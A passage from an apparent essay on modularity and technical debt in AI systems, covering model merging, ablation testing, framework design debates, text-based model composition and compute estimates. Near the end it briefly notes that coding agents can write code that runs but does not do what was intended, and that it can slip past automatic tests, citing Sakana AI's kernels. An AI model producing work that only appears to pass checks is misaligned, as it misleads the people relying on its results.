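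*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entangled components and undocumented connections between models as problems. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the word "debt" because it suggests that engineers could eliminate these problems entirely. It argues that dependence on data and feedback between a model and the world are inherent to applied machine learning. This argument seems right for entanglement, since a network works by letting its parts adapt to each other. It is less convincing for undocumented connections, which a company can reduce by controlling who has access to a model.

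### Versions, merges and tests

Programmers use version control to see which lines of code changed, undo a change, or merge two people's work. Versions of a model are easy to save, though 100 full copies of V4 Pro would take up 80 TB. Understanding how two versions differ is much harder, because further training can slightly change almost every parameter.

Developers can keep changes to a model small by freezing it and training a separate, compact update. For one of V4 Pro's 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, the update can be the product of two thin matrices, 7,168 × 16 and 16 × 3,072, which together have about 164,000 parameters, or 0.7% as many as the original matrix. Developers can store many such updates and switch between them. But two updates trained separately may interfere when applied together, because neither was trained with the other present.

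Merging whole networks by averaging their weights can fail completely, even when the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two units can output whatever number it receives if the first unit passes on positive inputs and the second passes on negative ones. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so its first unit's weights are −1 and its second unit's are 1. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

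Merging works better when the copies start from the same trained model and don't drift far apart, because each unit then tends to keep its role. DiLoCo, the method for training at distant sites, relies on this. Ericsson's *Framework-Agnostic Libraries are needed* (2025) mentions Flower, a tool for federated learning, in which many devices train copies on their own data and combine the updates. These methods merge copies of one model, so they don't help much with joining a vision network from one laboratory to a planning network from another.

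Testing one part alone is also difficult, because a layer in the middle of a network has no known correct output to compare against. Engineers can instead remove a part and test the whole system again, as Sculley and colleagues recommend for a model's inputs. V4 Pro has over 23,000 experts that its router chooses among, and testing the removal of each one would take as many evaluations. Those tests would still miss pairs of experts that can replace each other, where removing either one does no harm but removing both does. Checking every pair would take 274 million evaluations.

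Reuse works much better for whole models. Developers routinely train a finished language model further for a new purpose, although this can damage skills it already had. They can also add a fact without changing any parameters by putting it in the prompt. This is simple and easy to undo, but the model must reprocess the text for each request unless the results are cached. V4 Pro needs about 1e15 FLOP to read a 10,000-token document, not counting most of the attention computation.

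### One framework or many small ones

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, thinks AI software needs to be far more modular. He and Tim Davis founded the company Modular, which sells such software. Their essay for the company (Modular, 2022) described PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA as sprawling systems that are hard to extend. Chip makers therefore build their own software, and users end up with dozens of incompatible tools.

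LLVM is their model for a solution. Earlier compilers were large single programs that other projects couldn't easily take apart. LLVM did about as well on ordinary code, but it is a set of libraries with clear interfaces. Other people used these libraries to create programming languages such as Rust and Swift, and the data company Snowflake used them to speed up database queries. Nobody had planned for these uses, and a database team would be unlikely to write a whole code generator just to speed up queries.

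Pete Warden, who worked on TensorFlow at Google, came to prefer small libraries that run only a few models, such as llama.cpp for language models and whisper.cpp for speech recognition. In *The Unstoppable Rise of Disposable ML Frameworks* (2023), he calls them disposable because developers replace them when models change. He argues that general frameworks are designed to hide their complexity, but users have to deal with it as soon as they care about speed. They need to know whether a layer fits in the chip's memory, or whether one operation is running on the slow main processor. In a small library, they can read the code and fix the problem. Warden maintained TensorFlow for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, for a couple of years, but gave up because each new feature could bring in more outside code that he had to make work.

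He compares this with video games in the 1990s. The first PlayStation had 2 MB of memory, so studios wrote new graphics software for each game, and their attempts at a shared engine kept failing. He concedes that general engines such as Unity and Unreal won after decades. He also accepts his former colleagues' worry that if there are many small libraries, someone has to add support for each new chip to every one of them.

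Shared tools have improved since then. Ericsson lists Keras 3, which runs one model definition on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and ONNX, a file format for moving models between programs. Moving a model can still cause unnoticed errors. PyTorch, for example, normally puts an image's colour channels before its height and width, while TensorFlow and JAX put them last.

Warden's argument is strongest for running a popular model on limited hardware, where a few weeks of tuning can save a lot of chips. Lattner's is stronger for unusual designs, which may never attract enough users to justify their own library. Reusable tools such as ThunderKittens have already made some unusual designs much faster. Neither approach makes it possible to combine trained parts. LLVM's libraries can be combined because programmers can specify what each one must do, but nobody can do this for a layer in the middle of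 a network.

### Parts that communicate in text

The most general AI systems so far came from training large networks as a whole, mostly with variations of one architecture, rather than from searching a library of modules. V4 Pro contains thousands of experts, but they were trained together with their router, so a developer can't simply move one into another model. This is evidence against the idea that general AI requires composable modules, though a search might still find a design that needs less hardware.

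Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that language models already let users get new behaviour by writing an instruction in English instead of designing a benchmark or an architecture. Programs can write these instructions too, and much of today's composition works this way. One model writes a request, and another model or an ordinary tool answers it.

The commenter who proposed the module library noticed that text works well for connecting modules because it contains everything the next model needs to continue. Two different models could take turns writing the tokens of one answer, and either can be replaced without retraining the other.

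Text carries much less information than the connections inside a network. Each token V4 Pro writes is one of 129,000 possibilities and so conveys at most 17 bits, while the list of 7,168 numbers that passes between its layers takes about 115,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Many of those bits may be redundant, but a model that must put its results into words will often lose some detail.

Handing work from one model to another also takes computation, because the second model normally can't use the first one's key-value cache, so it has to read the text itself. If the second model is the size of V4 Pro, reading 25,000 tokens takes about 2.5e15 FLOP, as much as writing for 42 minutes at ten tokens per second. Another forum user guessed that adding memory and planning to a language model in this way might produce general AI with about ten times as many model calls as ordinary prompting. For a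 model like V4 Pro working at human speed, that would raise the requirement from 1e12 to 1e13 FLOP/s. The guess is very rough, but even ten times that would only reach Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14.

Systems that communicate in text can still accumulate technical debt. A developer may adjust a prompt to suit one model, and a better model may respond to it differently. Other programs may also depend on the exact wording of a model's answer.

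### Agents that write the missing code

Coding agents weaken the premise that scattered, hand-made code holds back progress. If an agent can read a paper and write its method in whatever framework a team uses, nobody needs to add the method to a shared library first. The commenter expected AI to be able to write such code if necessary, and agents already help engineers write kernels.

Checking that code works is easier than checking that it reproduces a paper's result. A paper may leave out a setting that matters, and an agent may write a program that runs without errors but doesn't do what the paper describes. An automatic test may miss this, as happened with Sakana AI's kernels. Agents can also add to technical debt if teams keep every experiment the agents write. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of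 obsolete experimental code.

Testing a reimplemented technique usually requires training a model with it. A test with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens takes 5.9e21 FLOP, or about three weeks on eight H100s at Llama 3's speed. If an agent writes ten versions, testing them all in the same three weeks takes 80 chips. Agents therefore make the commenter's last premise more plausible, because as code becomes easier to write, progress depends more on having the hardware to test it.
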